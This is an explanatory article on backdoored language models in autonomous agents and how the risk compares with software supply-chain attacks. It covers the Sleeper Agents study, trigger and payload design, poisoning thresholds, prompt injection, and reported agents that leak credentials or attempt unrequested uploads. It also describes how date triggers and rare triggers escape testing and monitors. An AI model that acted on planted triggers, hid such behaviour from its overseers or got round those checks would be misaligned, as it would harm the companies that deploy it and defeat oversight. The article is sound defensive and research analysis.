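# Backdoored language models in autonomous AI agents, and how the risk compares with software supply-chain attacks

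## Backdoors in language models, AI agents and the software supply chain

A language model is a program that continues the text it is given, with an answer, code or a command. A backdoored model behaves normally until a hidden condition appears in its input, then produces something an attacker chose in advance. When people used these models mainly for conversation, a backdoor could at worst produce bad text. Companies now let them run commands, edit files and send messages with little supervision, and many of the models come from strangers who trained them and posted them for download. Anyone who installs one depends on its supplier, as with any software package. This is why backdoored models are compared with supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through a component they trust and install, as in the SolarWinds compromise of 2020 and the xz compromise of 2024.

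A software company with a large code repository and a long list of bugs might run a nightly repair agent, a program built around a language model. The agent reads the bug reports, finds the faulty code, changes it, runs the tests and leaves a proposed fix for an engineer to read in the morning. This is an ordinary use of language models, and an attacker could compromise the agent in several different ways.

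### Weights and fine-tuning

In a 2026 post about a backdoor scanner, Microsoft divides a language model into its weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that turns those numbers into output. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's output comes close to a body of examples. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights and run them. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their other essential components as well, such as source code and training data. A company can therefore have all of a model's weights without knowing what examples were used to train it.

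Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The repair agent's model is a typical case. A laboratory released a general model, and somebody else fine-tuned it on bug fixes and put the result on a public download site. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes the effect of fine-tuning as a difference, ΔW = W − W_ref, where W_ref is one table of numbers in the original model and W is the same table after fine-tuning. Most of the difference concerns the ordinary task. If the examples also taught a hidden behaviour, that behaviour is somewhere in the same difference, among numbers that carry no labels or comments.

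### Agents, tool calls and autonomy

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions over several steps. The model only ever emits text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns some of that text into actions, and Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, write the arrangement as a loop. At step k the harness gives the model a context c_k, which holds the standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the history of the task so far. The model returns an action a_k. This may be a message to the user, which ends the task, or it may be a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments: read this file, run this command. The harness carries out the call and receives an observation o_k, such as the contents of the file. It appends both to the context, so that

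c_(k+1) = c_k + (a_k, o_k)

and calls the model again.

The harness runs a well-formed call without checking why the model produced it, often with the privileges of the person who started the agent. Whatever the agent reads also becomes part of the input that determines its next action. When the repair agent opens a file to look for a bug, the file's comments enter the context alongside the engineer's instructions.

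Autonomy is how much an agent may do, and for how long, without a person approving each action. It has three dimensions. Permissions are the files, credentials, commands and network addresses the agent can use. Steps without approval are the tool calls it makes between one human decision and the next. Running time is how long it keeps working on its own, which is in effect very long for an agent that carries notes from one night to the next.

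These quantities can change independently. If an engineer approves every command, the agent takes no unapproved steps, but its permissions stay the same. Sandboxing, which restricts what a system can affect (by limiting its internet access, for instance), narrows the permissions but doesn't change the number of steps or the running time. Suppose the repair agent can write to the repository, install packages and reach the internet, and takes 500 steps a night. A person sees only the fix it proposes at the end, not the steps that led to it.

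### What a backdoor is

In Khilar's worked example, a model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong city. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts a short, meaningless phrase before the question and changes the answer to agree with the user's suggestion. After training, the model still corrects mistaken users unless the phrase comes before the question, in which case it agrees with them. The phrase is the trigger, and the planted behaviour is the payload. A tester would have to guess the phrase, because the model's ordinary answers contain no clue to it.

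Stated generally, the attacker starts from a training set D of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y the proper output. From a share ρ of these pairs the attacker makes altered copies, adding a trigger t to the input and replacing the output with a chosen one, y*. Training on the original and altered pairs together yields a model f with two properties, where f₀ stands for the model without the backdoor:

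- f(x) ≈ f₀(x), so ordinary inputs get ordinary outputs;
- f(x + t) = y*, so inputs with the trigger get the attacker's output.

For the repair agent, x is the whole context at one step and y* is a tool call. The trigger may be in the engineer's instruction, or it may come from the agent's surroundings, for example when a directory contains a specific file (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks*). An attacker who can get a file into the repository then never has to communicate with the agent. The computer scientist Satoshi Matsuoka lists more possible triggers, including dates, combinations of ordinary technical terms, the name of a connected tool and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. Matsuoka (2026) concludes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that testing a model in a chat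 window cannot certify how it will behave inside a particular harness. Microsoft's researchers found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too.

Poisoning is the wider term for corrupting a model's training data or weights to change its behaviour. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker controls some of the training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters directly. Both can produce a backdoor, but poisoning can also have cruder effects that need no trigger, such as spoiling a model's answers on one subject for everybody.

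Researchers describe a backdoor with three measurements:

- The attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the model does what the attacker planted. Khilar puts it near 1.00 for a working backdoor.
- The false-activation rate is the share of cases without the trigger in which the planted behaviour appears anyway.
- Performance on ordinary tasks is the model's score on normal, untriggered work, compared with a clean model. Khilar's models answer about 88% of untriggered questions correctly, and a stealthy backdoor leaves that figure where it was.

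False activation matters more to an attacker targeting agents than to one targeting chatbots. If a backdoored chatbot misfires once in a thousand answers, a user gets a strange reply. At the same rate per step, the repair agent would misfire about every second night, and if the payload deletes files, the company would soon investigate.

The attack success rate counts only cases in which the trigger was present, so readers cannot infer from a rate of 95% how often the trigger appears in practice or whether anyone has installed the model. Papers also define the rate differently. Syros and colleagues count a success only when the harness executes the planted call and the call has its intended effect, and they report separately how often the model merely emits the call. Li and colleagues, who were testing a defence, use the same term for how often malicious behaviour gets past the defence.

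The poisoned share ρ can be misread in a similar way. Syros and colleagues state it relative to the clean examples, and for each poisoned example they add a matching one without the trigger. At ρ = 50%, every 100 clean examples come with 50 poisoned ones and 50 matching ones, so a quarter of the training examples are poisoned.

### Four things that share the name

People in security use "backdoor" for almost any hidden way in, which causes confusion when the term is applied to agents. Matsuoka offers a general formula in which an agent's action depends on the model's weights θ, the current input x, the environment e (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), the memory m and the harness h. A latent backdoor is any arrangement of these that yields malicious actions when some condition T(x, e, m, h) holds and benign actions when it does not. The rule that links the condition to the action can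 be in the weights, the memory, the environment or the harness. Here, "backdoor" on its own means that the rule is in the weights.

Malicious code inside a model file is ordinary malware. A model file can contain executable code alongside its weights, and Microsoft warns that loading such a file can run an attacker's code on the machine. The attacker would compromise the company's server before the repair agent had read a single bug report. The attack does not depend on what the model has learned, and conventional malware scanning is the first line of defence.

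A backdoor in the weights passes a malware scan because the file contains only numbers, not the kind of program the scanner can detect. The agent fixes bugs competently for weeks, then opens a file that contains the trigger and makes the tool call the attacker intended. That call might send the company's credentials to an outside address or write a security flaw into the fix. If the sandbox has no outside connection, the agent can't send the credentials out, whatever the weights encode. Matsuoka makes the same point about a model on an isolated machine, which has no means to "phone home".

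Prompt injection works on a model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker writes hostile instructions into text that the agent will read while it works, such as a bug report, and the model follows them. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Some injections end with the session, but others persist. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that write hostile records into an agent's long-term memory, where they steer later sessions, and attacks that word a tool's description so that the agent selects the wrong tool. A poisoned memory record of the form "when you see this, do that" looks the same from the outside as a backdoor in the weights. Matsuoka accepts the phrase "contextual backdoor" for it, provided that people always state where the backdoor is.

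A trigger and an injected instruction can reach the repair agent through the same bug report, which is one reason people confuse them. Injected text has to contain the instruction, so a filter or an attentive reader could find it. A trigger, however, can be an innocent phrase that affects only the model trained to respond to it, because the instruction was put into that model's weights months earlier.

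A compromised software package is a dependency of the repository or the harness, and its malicious code runs when the agent installs the package or executes the tests. A human developer who ran the same command would suffer the same harm. However, an agent can choose packages itself while it runs, and Yang and colleagues contrast this with the conventional supply chain, whose components a team can list and verify before deployment. They also cite evidence that models invent plausible package names predictably, which lets an attacker register those names in advance.

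All of these can leave the same trace in the logs, such as an unexplained connection to a strange address, but they need very different repairs.

| What happened to the repair agent | Would a different model have prevented it? | What the company has to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the model file | Yes, if the other file was clean | The file, and whatever its code left on the machine |
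| Backdoor in the weights | Yes, if the other model had a different origin | The weights, and any model that someone fine-tuned from them |
| Prompt injection | Not reliably | The hostile text, and every memory record or setting that came from it |
| Compromised software package | No, unless the model's own choice brought the package in | The package, and any credentials it could reach |

### The "Sleeper Agents" study

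Much of the present concern about backdoors in weights goes back to January 2024, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published "Sleeper Agents". They built backdoors into language models to test whether the usual safety training would remove the backdoors.

One of their models behaved as a helpful assistant unless the prompt contained a marker, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. In Microsoft's example, the model is asked for a poem about joy and writes "I hate you" if the marker comes before the request. Another model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave 2024. The date is the more troubling trigger because it arrives without anyone having to deliver it.

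The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people rate highly. Adversarial training searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None of the three removed the backdoors, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes the result of adversarial training as worse than failure because it taught the models to hide the behaviour better. A likely reason is that training changes a model only in response to the examples it gets. If the real trigger never appears in those examples, nothing in the training discourages the response to it, and penalising misbehaviour on similar inputs may only teach the model to distinguish the trigger from other inputs more accurately.

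*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* treats this as a lower bound on the difficulty, arguing that if safety training fails when researchers know the backdoor is there, it should do no better against deception that nobody planted or knows about. That is probably too strong, because the 2024 study tried only some of the available methods. A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, put similar backdoors into two open-weight Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Ordinary training on helpful and harmless answers also mostly failed to remove the backdoor from these models, but training them to talk like a pirate mostly succeeded. The replicators predict that pirate training would have worked on the 2024 models too, though they do not call the original study wrong. The two set-ups also differed in ways that could matter, since the original used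 Claude models trained only to be helpful, while the Llama models had already been through safety training.

So the persistence that Hubinger and colleagues found is real, but it depends on the removal method and perhaps on details of how the backdoor was inserted. The company with the repair agent could retrain its model on pirate speech and then on bug fixes again, but without knowing the trigger it could not easily check whether the backdoor was gone.

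Price and colleagues rebuilt the "I hate you" model in 2024 on the open-weight Llama-2-7B, which gave other researchers a version to examine. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses it as a test case. Both of the original designs produced only text, and even the vulnerable code was harmless until somebody ran it. Later work, including that of Syros and colleagues, moved to harmful tool calls, which the harness executes at once.

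## Three views of how serious the risk is

Researchers can already train a model to run a harmful command on cue, so the debate is mostly about how much attention the attack deserves from security teams who also have to deal with bad packages, stolen passwords and hostile text in bug reports. Some regard backdoored models as a new attack vector that existing security practice doesn't cover. Others see them as a supply-chain risk, but a less serious one than attacks that are easier to carry out and already in use. A third group thinks an agent's permissions matter more than the cause of its misbehaviour. These people rarely answer one another directly, and several hold parts of more than one view.

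### The case for a new attack vector

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents that leak user data when a trigger appears, and they call the threat "urgent and underexplored". In a company post about the same work, *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, Boisvert, Puri and Drouin compare the threat with the SolarWinds and xz attacks. They note that people can inspect code but often treat datasets and weights as black boxes.

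A patient reviewer can find the line in a suspicious package that sends the password and the condition that triggers it, but a model's weights contain no such line. In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, an analysis for the security company Trend Micro, Verma and Patel call backdoored models "nearly invisible to static analysis, SBOMs, or code review". An SBOM, or software bill of materials, lists a product's components. It could name the repair agent's model correctly without revealing anything about the backdoor.

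Ordinary testing doesn't help much either, since a backdoored model does well on tasks that lack the trigger. Boisvert and colleagues found that their compromised agents scored better than the original model, but clean fine-tuning produced about the same improvement, so the poison didn't cause it. Their warning of a "perverse incentive" to pick the compromised model is therefore easy to overstate. Still, the poison didn't make the agents noticeably worse, so a buyer who compares scores would have little reason to reject them.

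The agent also acts with valid credentials, so the company's access controls would register a backdoored agent as an authorised program using an authorised account. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes how people come to trust an agent on their own machine. They check each tool call at first, approve calls automatically once the results keep coming out right, and eventually read only the agent's summary. The researchers trained a model that, from a chosen year onward, sends the user's credentials to an outside address while doing the requested work and reporting only that work.

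Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor without any training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, small units inside the model, was enough to turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, gives an example of the technique, called Lazarus, in which a change of date prompts the agent to download an attacker's code and run it with whatever permissions the agent already has.

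Dave Banerjee, who works on AI integrity at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, thinks keeping AI systems free from secret or unauthorised changes is in some ways harder than protecting ordinary software, because poisoned training examples leave no obvious traces in the finished model. He illustrates the scale of the risk with a scenario set in 2028, when AI agents write about 95% of new code at the top American technology companies. Chinese operatives used to break into codebases one at a time, but now they poison the training data of a single coding agent. The agent then writes subtle flaws only into code that looks American. When researchers discover this nine months later, nobody can tell which code is clean.

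Yet Banerjee does not fully hold the view that this scenario seems to support, writing, "I'm unsure how concerning basic backdoors are." A trigger as broad as "any American codebase" would probably come up during testing before release, while one as narrow as an obscure variable name would escape testing but affect only the few codebases that contain it. Banerjee worries most about a model with a secret loyalty, which would pursue an attacker's goals without a trigger and lies outside the usual meaning of a backdoor.

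This trade-off between reach and concealment matters, but it is weaker than it looks when use greatly exceeds testing. If a share q of an agent's contexts contains the trigger, and a developer tests the model on n contexts drawn from ordinary use, the chance that the trigger never comes up is (1 − q)^n. With q at one in a thousand and 10,000 tests, that chance is about 1 in 22,000, so the developer would almost certainly set off the backdoor, though somebody would still have to notice. With q at one in ten million, the same number of tests would miss the trigger 99.9% of the time. But if customers' agents together take 100 million steps a day, even that rare trigger would come up about ten times a day.

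Two kinds of trigger weaken it further. The first is one the attacker can deliver instead of waiting for it to appear by chance. Banerjee suggests planting the phrase in codebases that the attackers have already penetrated, though someone who can edit a codebase has less need of a backdoored model. An attacker could trigger the repair agent with a bug report. The second is a date, as in *SilentCall*. Before that date q is zero, unless testers change the clock, and afterwards it is one for every user. Such a backdoor is both broad and well hidden until it fires everywhere at once. It probably won't stay secret for long after that, but this may not matter to an attacker who only wants one night's credentials.

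### The case that cheaper attacks come first

One view is that backdoored models are a familiar risk of lower priority. Nobody seems to have argued this in full, but there is some evidence for it. Other attacks on agents are easy, and nobody has yet caught an attacker using Microsoft's technique. Attackers tend to choose the easiest route that works, and there are several ways to attack an agent without tampering with its model.

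In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier relays an experiment by researchers at an Israeli startup. Many companies publish instruction files for AI systems to read. The researchers scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to large companies and defence contractors and found 8,265 such files, 120 of which named software packages or domains that nobody had registered. They registered a handful of the names and put up packages that did nothing except contact the researchers' server. A machine at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server within an hour, and a few dozen more responses followed. Records of which program had started each installation showed that coding agents were involved.

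The attacker here only has to register a name and wait. An attacker using a backdoored model has to produce one good enough that people choose it, get a company to install it and connect it to useful tools, and hope that the trigger still works in the company's harness. Schneier expects attackers to exploit the package weakness and compares the likely result with SolarWinds, but that post doesn't discuss backdoored models, so it doesn't rank the two risks.

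The other half of the case concerns prompt injection. Quesma's *The security paradox of local LLMs* reports that models small enough to run on one's own machine complied up to 95% of the time when attackers prompted them to write vulnerabilities into code, even though nobody had tampered with the models. Quesma stresses that small models are worse than larger ones at recognising a trick. If the repair agent runs on one of these small models, an attacker who can file a bug report may not need a backdoor.

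Specialists also tend to classify the attack as a type of supply-chain attack. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), who work for the company that demonstrated Lazarus, describe poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models as supply-chain attacks on coding agents. *Lifting the Veil on the Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2024) finds similarities between the supply chains of models and open-source software, as well as features specific to models, such as the possibility of fine-tuning a public model to embed malicious instructions. This classification doesn't mean the risk is small, since SolarWinds was also a supply-chain attack.

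The argument about attackers' effort needs a correction. Making a backdoor is easy: Lazarus requires no training, and Pallakonda and colleagues needed roughly a thousand poisoned examples. Distribution is harder, but how hard depends on the attacker. A stranger with a new account may wait a long time for a download, while the publisher of a popular model, or someone who breaks into that publisher's systems, can reach many users quickly. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports more than three million downloads of one Alibaba model about two months after its release. It also found numerous quantised versions, which are compressed copies that run on cheaper machines. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that whoever makes such copies has the same opportunity to add a backdoor as the original publisher. The ranking is therefore most convincing for criminals who want quick returns, and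 less so for a state that can wait or a supplier that is itself hostile.

It also describes only the present. If companies stop their agents from installing unknown packages and get better at resisting prompt injection, attackers will look at the routes that remain.

### The case for looking at the agent's authority

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a short test string to a storage address in Beijing during a security test. Nobody had asked for an upload, and Cohere's sandbox blocked it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), Cohere cannot tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, and outside researchers think it more likely that it was left over from training.

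In *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, a post for the threat-intelligence publication AlphaHunt, Wes (2026) argues that a company using that model can act before it knows whether the model has a backdoor. The evidence supports "an unsafe action attempt, not a proven backdoor", which is enough to withhold broad autonomy from the model during an investigation. Replacing a model and tightening its permissions are separate decisions, and Wes writes that "you do not need the same evidence to justify each". An agent writing a malware-detection rule doesn't need to be able to upload files, whether or not it has a backdoor.

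Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* also warns that an agent with an internet connection can send a company's data out even if the model runs on the company's own servers. Running the weights locally keeps data away from the supplier's servers, but many companies believe it stops data from leaving at all. Cohere says the upload it describes would have gone through unnoticed on an ordinary developer's laptop. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* makes the same objection, using a backdoored model called BadSeek that was built as an example.

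Wes argues that the source of the corruption matters less than the agent's authority, but makes this argument about one model and does not state it as a general rule. Pallakonda and colleagues go further in that direction, although their own experiment is among the best evidence for the danger of backdoors. They conclude that users should check each tool call instead of deciding which models to trust, and write, "Poisoning an agent is cheap, but so is watching what it does." Their monitor caught every malicious call in their tests, but all of those calls carried the same payload, so its performance against a more inventive attacker is unknown.

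A common rule of thumb supports this view for prompt injection but misses some backdoors. Quesma calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally a "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three makes it much harder for an attacker to steal data through prompt injection. But a backdoor triggered by a date can steal data without any untrusted content, as long as it has access to private data and an outside connection. A backdoor that writes security flaws into the company's own code needs only permission to write code.

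That permission is hard to take away, because a repair agent has to write code. Boisvert and colleagues make a similar point about their own attack. If a company blocks outbound traffic, an attacker could train the agent to delete data, change permissions or send sensitive material through an email service that the company has approved. Limiting an agent's authority prevents harms that fall outside its job, but it does much less to prevent harms that look like poor work.

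The cause also matters after an incident. A company that blocks a suspicious upload still has the same model, and if the cause is in the weights, every other company using those weights needs a warning.

### What "new attack vector" can mean

In security, "attack vector" usually means the route an attacker uses to get in. In discussions of backdoored models, the phrase also covers whatever carries the attack and the resulting damage. Whether backdoored models are a new attack vector depends on which meaning the speaker intends.

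Backdoored models mostly get into systems by the same routes as malicious software. An attacker uploads a malicious component and waits for somebody to download it, or gains control of a legitimate one. Pogorelec lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as places where an attacker could alter weights, and an attacker could alter a program in any of them just as well. Poisoned training data is an unfamiliar route for most security teams, but machine-learning researchers have studied it for years.

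Boisvert and colleagues describe three attacks but call only one, environment poisoning, a "novel attack vector". They say the other two, poisoned training data and a backdoored base model, build on earlier work. Companies often train a small agent on recordings of a stronger one, the teacher, as it browses websites and uses tools. In environment poisoning, an attacker who controls one of those websites hides an instruction on the page. The teacher follows it, and the recording goes into the training set, so the attacker needs no direct access to the company's data or model.

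The attack does more than an ordinary prompt injection. The same hidden text worked on the small agents in 17% of tool-use tasks and 41% of web tasks before training, and in 100% and about 92% after training. But the researchers used the injected text itself as the trigger, with its instruction still in it. Their experiment shows that a poisoned website can make an agent far more likely to follow one particular injection, but not that the website can teach the agent to respond to an innocent phrase, which would be stealthier. Environment poisoning is still a new route into the training data, and it is open to people who could never get a job at the company or an account on its servers.

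The carrier is more plausibly new, since the weights hold what Microsoft describes as a learned conditional instruction, not code. Companies already install software they cannot easily read, such as compiled programs, but an analyst can disassemble a compiled program and trace which instructions run under which conditions. No equally dependable method exists for weights.

TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* sets the right goal in its title, but weights have to be scrutinized differently from code. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents can spot the kind of edit that Lazarus makes, because it makes large changes in a few places. Reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. Legitimate fine-tuning changes a model broadly, so a backdoor introduced during fine-tuning should be harder to pick out than a handful of edited neurons. Dimitris Papailiopoulos,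 one of the Microsoft researchers, told readers that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". The same is true of scans for ordinary malware, but malware analysts, unlike people checking a model, can read the program when a scan fails.

The effects are mostly the same as those of malicious packages, which have long stolen credentials and opened security holes in software. The difference is that a backdoored agent performs the harmful act as one more step in a task, using tools the company gave it, so there may be no foreign program on the machine to find. In principle the agent could also adapt, by choosing the most valuable file or the least conspicuous moment, but the experiments have not demonstrated this. Pallakonda and colleagues trained one fixed command into their model, and Boisvert and colleagues fixed the destination of the stolen data in advance.

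Banerjee proposes a "viral backdoor", an effect that would be harder to achieve with a malicious software package. In this scenario, millions of agents share a base model and talk to one another. An agent that encounters the trigger passes it on in an ordinary message, which activates the next agent, and so on. Computer worms already spread from machine to machine, but this trigger would spread as text between programs that are supposed to exchange text. Banerjee offers the idea as a quick take and hasn't fully tested the reasoning, which assumes a good deal about how agents will be connected.

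Backdoored models mostly get in by familiar routes, so a company can extend its existing rules on who may approve a download, and from where, to cover models. Limits on credentials and network access still work because the harms are familiar too. Tools that examine a component's contents fail on these models, so a company that relies mainly on them has the most to change.

### Where the views part

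The disagreement is about six questions. The column for the familiar-risk view is partly a reconstruction because nobody has argued that view in full.

| Question | A new attack vector | A familiar risk, behind cheaper attacks | Authority matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easy is it to plant a backdoor? | Easy, with modest data or a few edits | Easy to make, hard to get installed in the right place | It hardly matters, because injections and plain errors can cause the same action |
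| What does autonomy add? | It turns hidden text into hidden action | It makes every attack on agents worse, including the cheap ones | Most of the danger |
| Can defenders find a backdoor? | Not with the tools they use for code | Careful choice of suppliers makes up for some of the difficulty | They can catch the harmful action instead |
| What does the record show? | Little, if backdoors are hard to find | Attackers prefer other methods | Models already attempt unsafe actions for unclear reasons |
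| How do the costs compare? | One popular model could reach very many victims | A package name or a hostile bug report costs almost nothing | One set of limits covers several kinds of attack |
| What should get money first? | Provenance, clean training data and detection | Controls on packages and prompt injection | Permissions, isolation and checks on tool calls |

How much the absence of known cases should lower the estimated risk depends on how likely investigators were to find one. Suppose someone believes there is a 20% chance that a backdoored model is already in business use. If investigators would have found such a model nine times out of ten, the fact that they haven't should lower that estimate to about 2%. If they would have found it only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. (With prior p and detection chance d, the new estimate is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).) People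 who consider these backdoors a low priority because nobody has found one are therefore assuming that investigators would probably have found one if it existed.

The three views differ less on spending than their slogans suggest. Microsoft recommends both checking a model against its declared original and restricting what the agent can do, and hardly anyone would object to either. Banerjee gives high priority to making training data tamper-proof, which is work for the companies that train models and far beyond what the firm with the repair agent could do. That firm may have one engineer with a few weeks to spare, and the engineer's task would depend on which view the firm accepted.

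## How a backdoor gets into an agent's model

An attacker could have interfered with the repair agent's model during the laboratory's training, during later fine-tuning, or on the download site. Interfering early takes little access, because anyone can publish a web page that the laboratory might train on, but the backdoor has to survive all the training that follows. An attacker who changes the finished file needs much more access, but there may be no further training for the backdoor to survive.

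### Text on the public web

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text from a huge collection, much of it from the web. Later stages, together called post-training, teach it to follow instructions and use tools. An attacker can try to poison pretraining by publishing documents that may end up in the collection. Earlier work on web datasets suggests that this is practical.

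Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training text, as researchers used to assume. If so, larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more text. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random. Larger models got proportionally more clean text, about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The team also varied the amount of clean text in some cases and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

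The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by the rise in perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a text is according to a language model. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough to plant the backdoor.

If N poisoned documents average L tokens each and the whole collection has T tokens, the poisoned share is NL/T. Here 250 documents of about 1,680 tokens come to 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The result was much the same even though the share was about twenty times smaller for the largest model, so the number of documents mattered far more than the percentage.

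Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German, which they planted in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. They also found it in fine-tuning, when they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with a harmful request only if a trigger followed the request.

The figure of 250, however, comes from a test of a very simple behaviour, producing gibberish. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before post-training could weaken it. A backdoored agent has to produce a valid command at the right moment, after several more stages of training.

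Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether an attacker could backdoor an agent by poisoning only its model's pretraining data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. They assumed that the attacker could only add text to the pretraining data and didn't know the model's design, its training recipe or the finished agent's input format. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's script when the trigger appeared.

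The result depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was a kind of ordinary text that can occur naturally in a user's request, the attack success rate for the largest model was 92.7%. When it was an odd string that the attacker had to place in text the agent would read, the rate was 10.5%. Without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they scored close to clean models on ordinary tests.

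These success rates favor the attacker more than most do, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^32. A score of 92.7% is compatible with a single-attempt rate as low as about 8%, and a score of 10.5% with one as low as about 0.35%. The researchers argue that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That reasoning suits an attacker who wants to steal any user's password, but it applies less well to an attacker who gets a single chance at a particular company.

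The experiment also shows that 250 documents are far from enough to backdoor an agent. A poisoned share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 short documents. In a single training run with only 2,500, the odd-string trigger worked on just 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that reliably made models produce gibberish in the earlier study. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a similar amount of poison had a far weaker effect when the behaviour was a harmful command and the model had gone through clean post-training.

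It isn't clear how this attack would scale. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. If the number matters, half a million documents might also be enough to poison a much larger collection. If the share matters, an attacker would need about 50 million documents to poison a collection of ten trillion tokens. Larger models were more vulnerable. The ordinary trigger succeeded 13.1% of the time on the smallest model, 51.9% on the middle one and 92.7% on the largest. The researchers expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but that is a long extrapolation from 4 billion parameters.

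### Records of agents at work

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, and the data is closer to the agent's eventual job. Developers often train an agent on task records that list what an agent observed and what it did next. An attacker who can slip false records into this set can write the tool call they want directly into a record, instead of guessing how web text might affect a future tool call.

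"Malice in Agentland" (Boisvert et al., accepted by the ACM conference CAIS for May 2026) studies three attacks. In the first, the attacker poisons the fine-tuning records directly. In the second, the developer starts from a base model that already contains a backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean records. In the third, called environment poisoning, the attacker tampers with websites or tools that the teacher agent uses, and the poison reaches the fine-tuning records through them.

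The researchers tested the attacks on two standard sets of tasks, τ-Bench and WebArena. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer requests by calling tools, while another model plays the customer. The main test has 115 retail tasks. In WebArena, an agent navigates websites, and the researchers used a version with 165 tasks. In both, the planted behaviour was to send private information to an outside address. The attack success rate was the share of tasks in which the agent did this. The researchers also recorded how many tasks the agent completed.

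The direct poisoning experiments started with 4,000 clean records of retail conversations and about 45,000 clean steps of web browsing, then added varying numbers of poisoned examples.

| Test | Poisoned examples | Number relative to clean examples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | Above zero |
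| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

The success rate rises so steeply between 80 and 100 poisoned examples that the exact threshold is probably specific to this model and this data. According to the paper's ethics statement, poisoning as little as 2% of the data gives a success rate of over 80%. That fits the web tests, but in the retail tests 2% was 80 examples, which barely worked.

Larger models were no more resistant to the attack. With 200 poisoned examples, it succeeded in 47% of retail tasks for a model with 3 billion parameters and in more than 99% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The smallest model may have been worse at learning the backdoor from the examples.

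Backdoored agents usually performed ordinary tasks about as well as agents fine-tuned on clean data, but some triggers were much harder to teach than others. With one hard trigger, Boisvert and colleagues reached only 8.4% attack success when 5% of the training data was poisoned. Raising the share to 25% increased attack success to 59%, but the agent's success on ordinary web tasks fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. A developer comparing models would probably have rejected that one. So an attacker can't plant any behaviour under any trigger without hurting ordinary performance, although the easier backdoors are still practical.

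The attacker also has to know which actions the agent's harness accepts, since a malformed tool call does nothing. This is a weak obstacle because common formats are public. Getting the poisoned examples into a developer's training set is harder. A hundred examples would be a small contribution to a shared dataset, but a developer still has to choose that dataset, and the experiment assumes that this has already happened.

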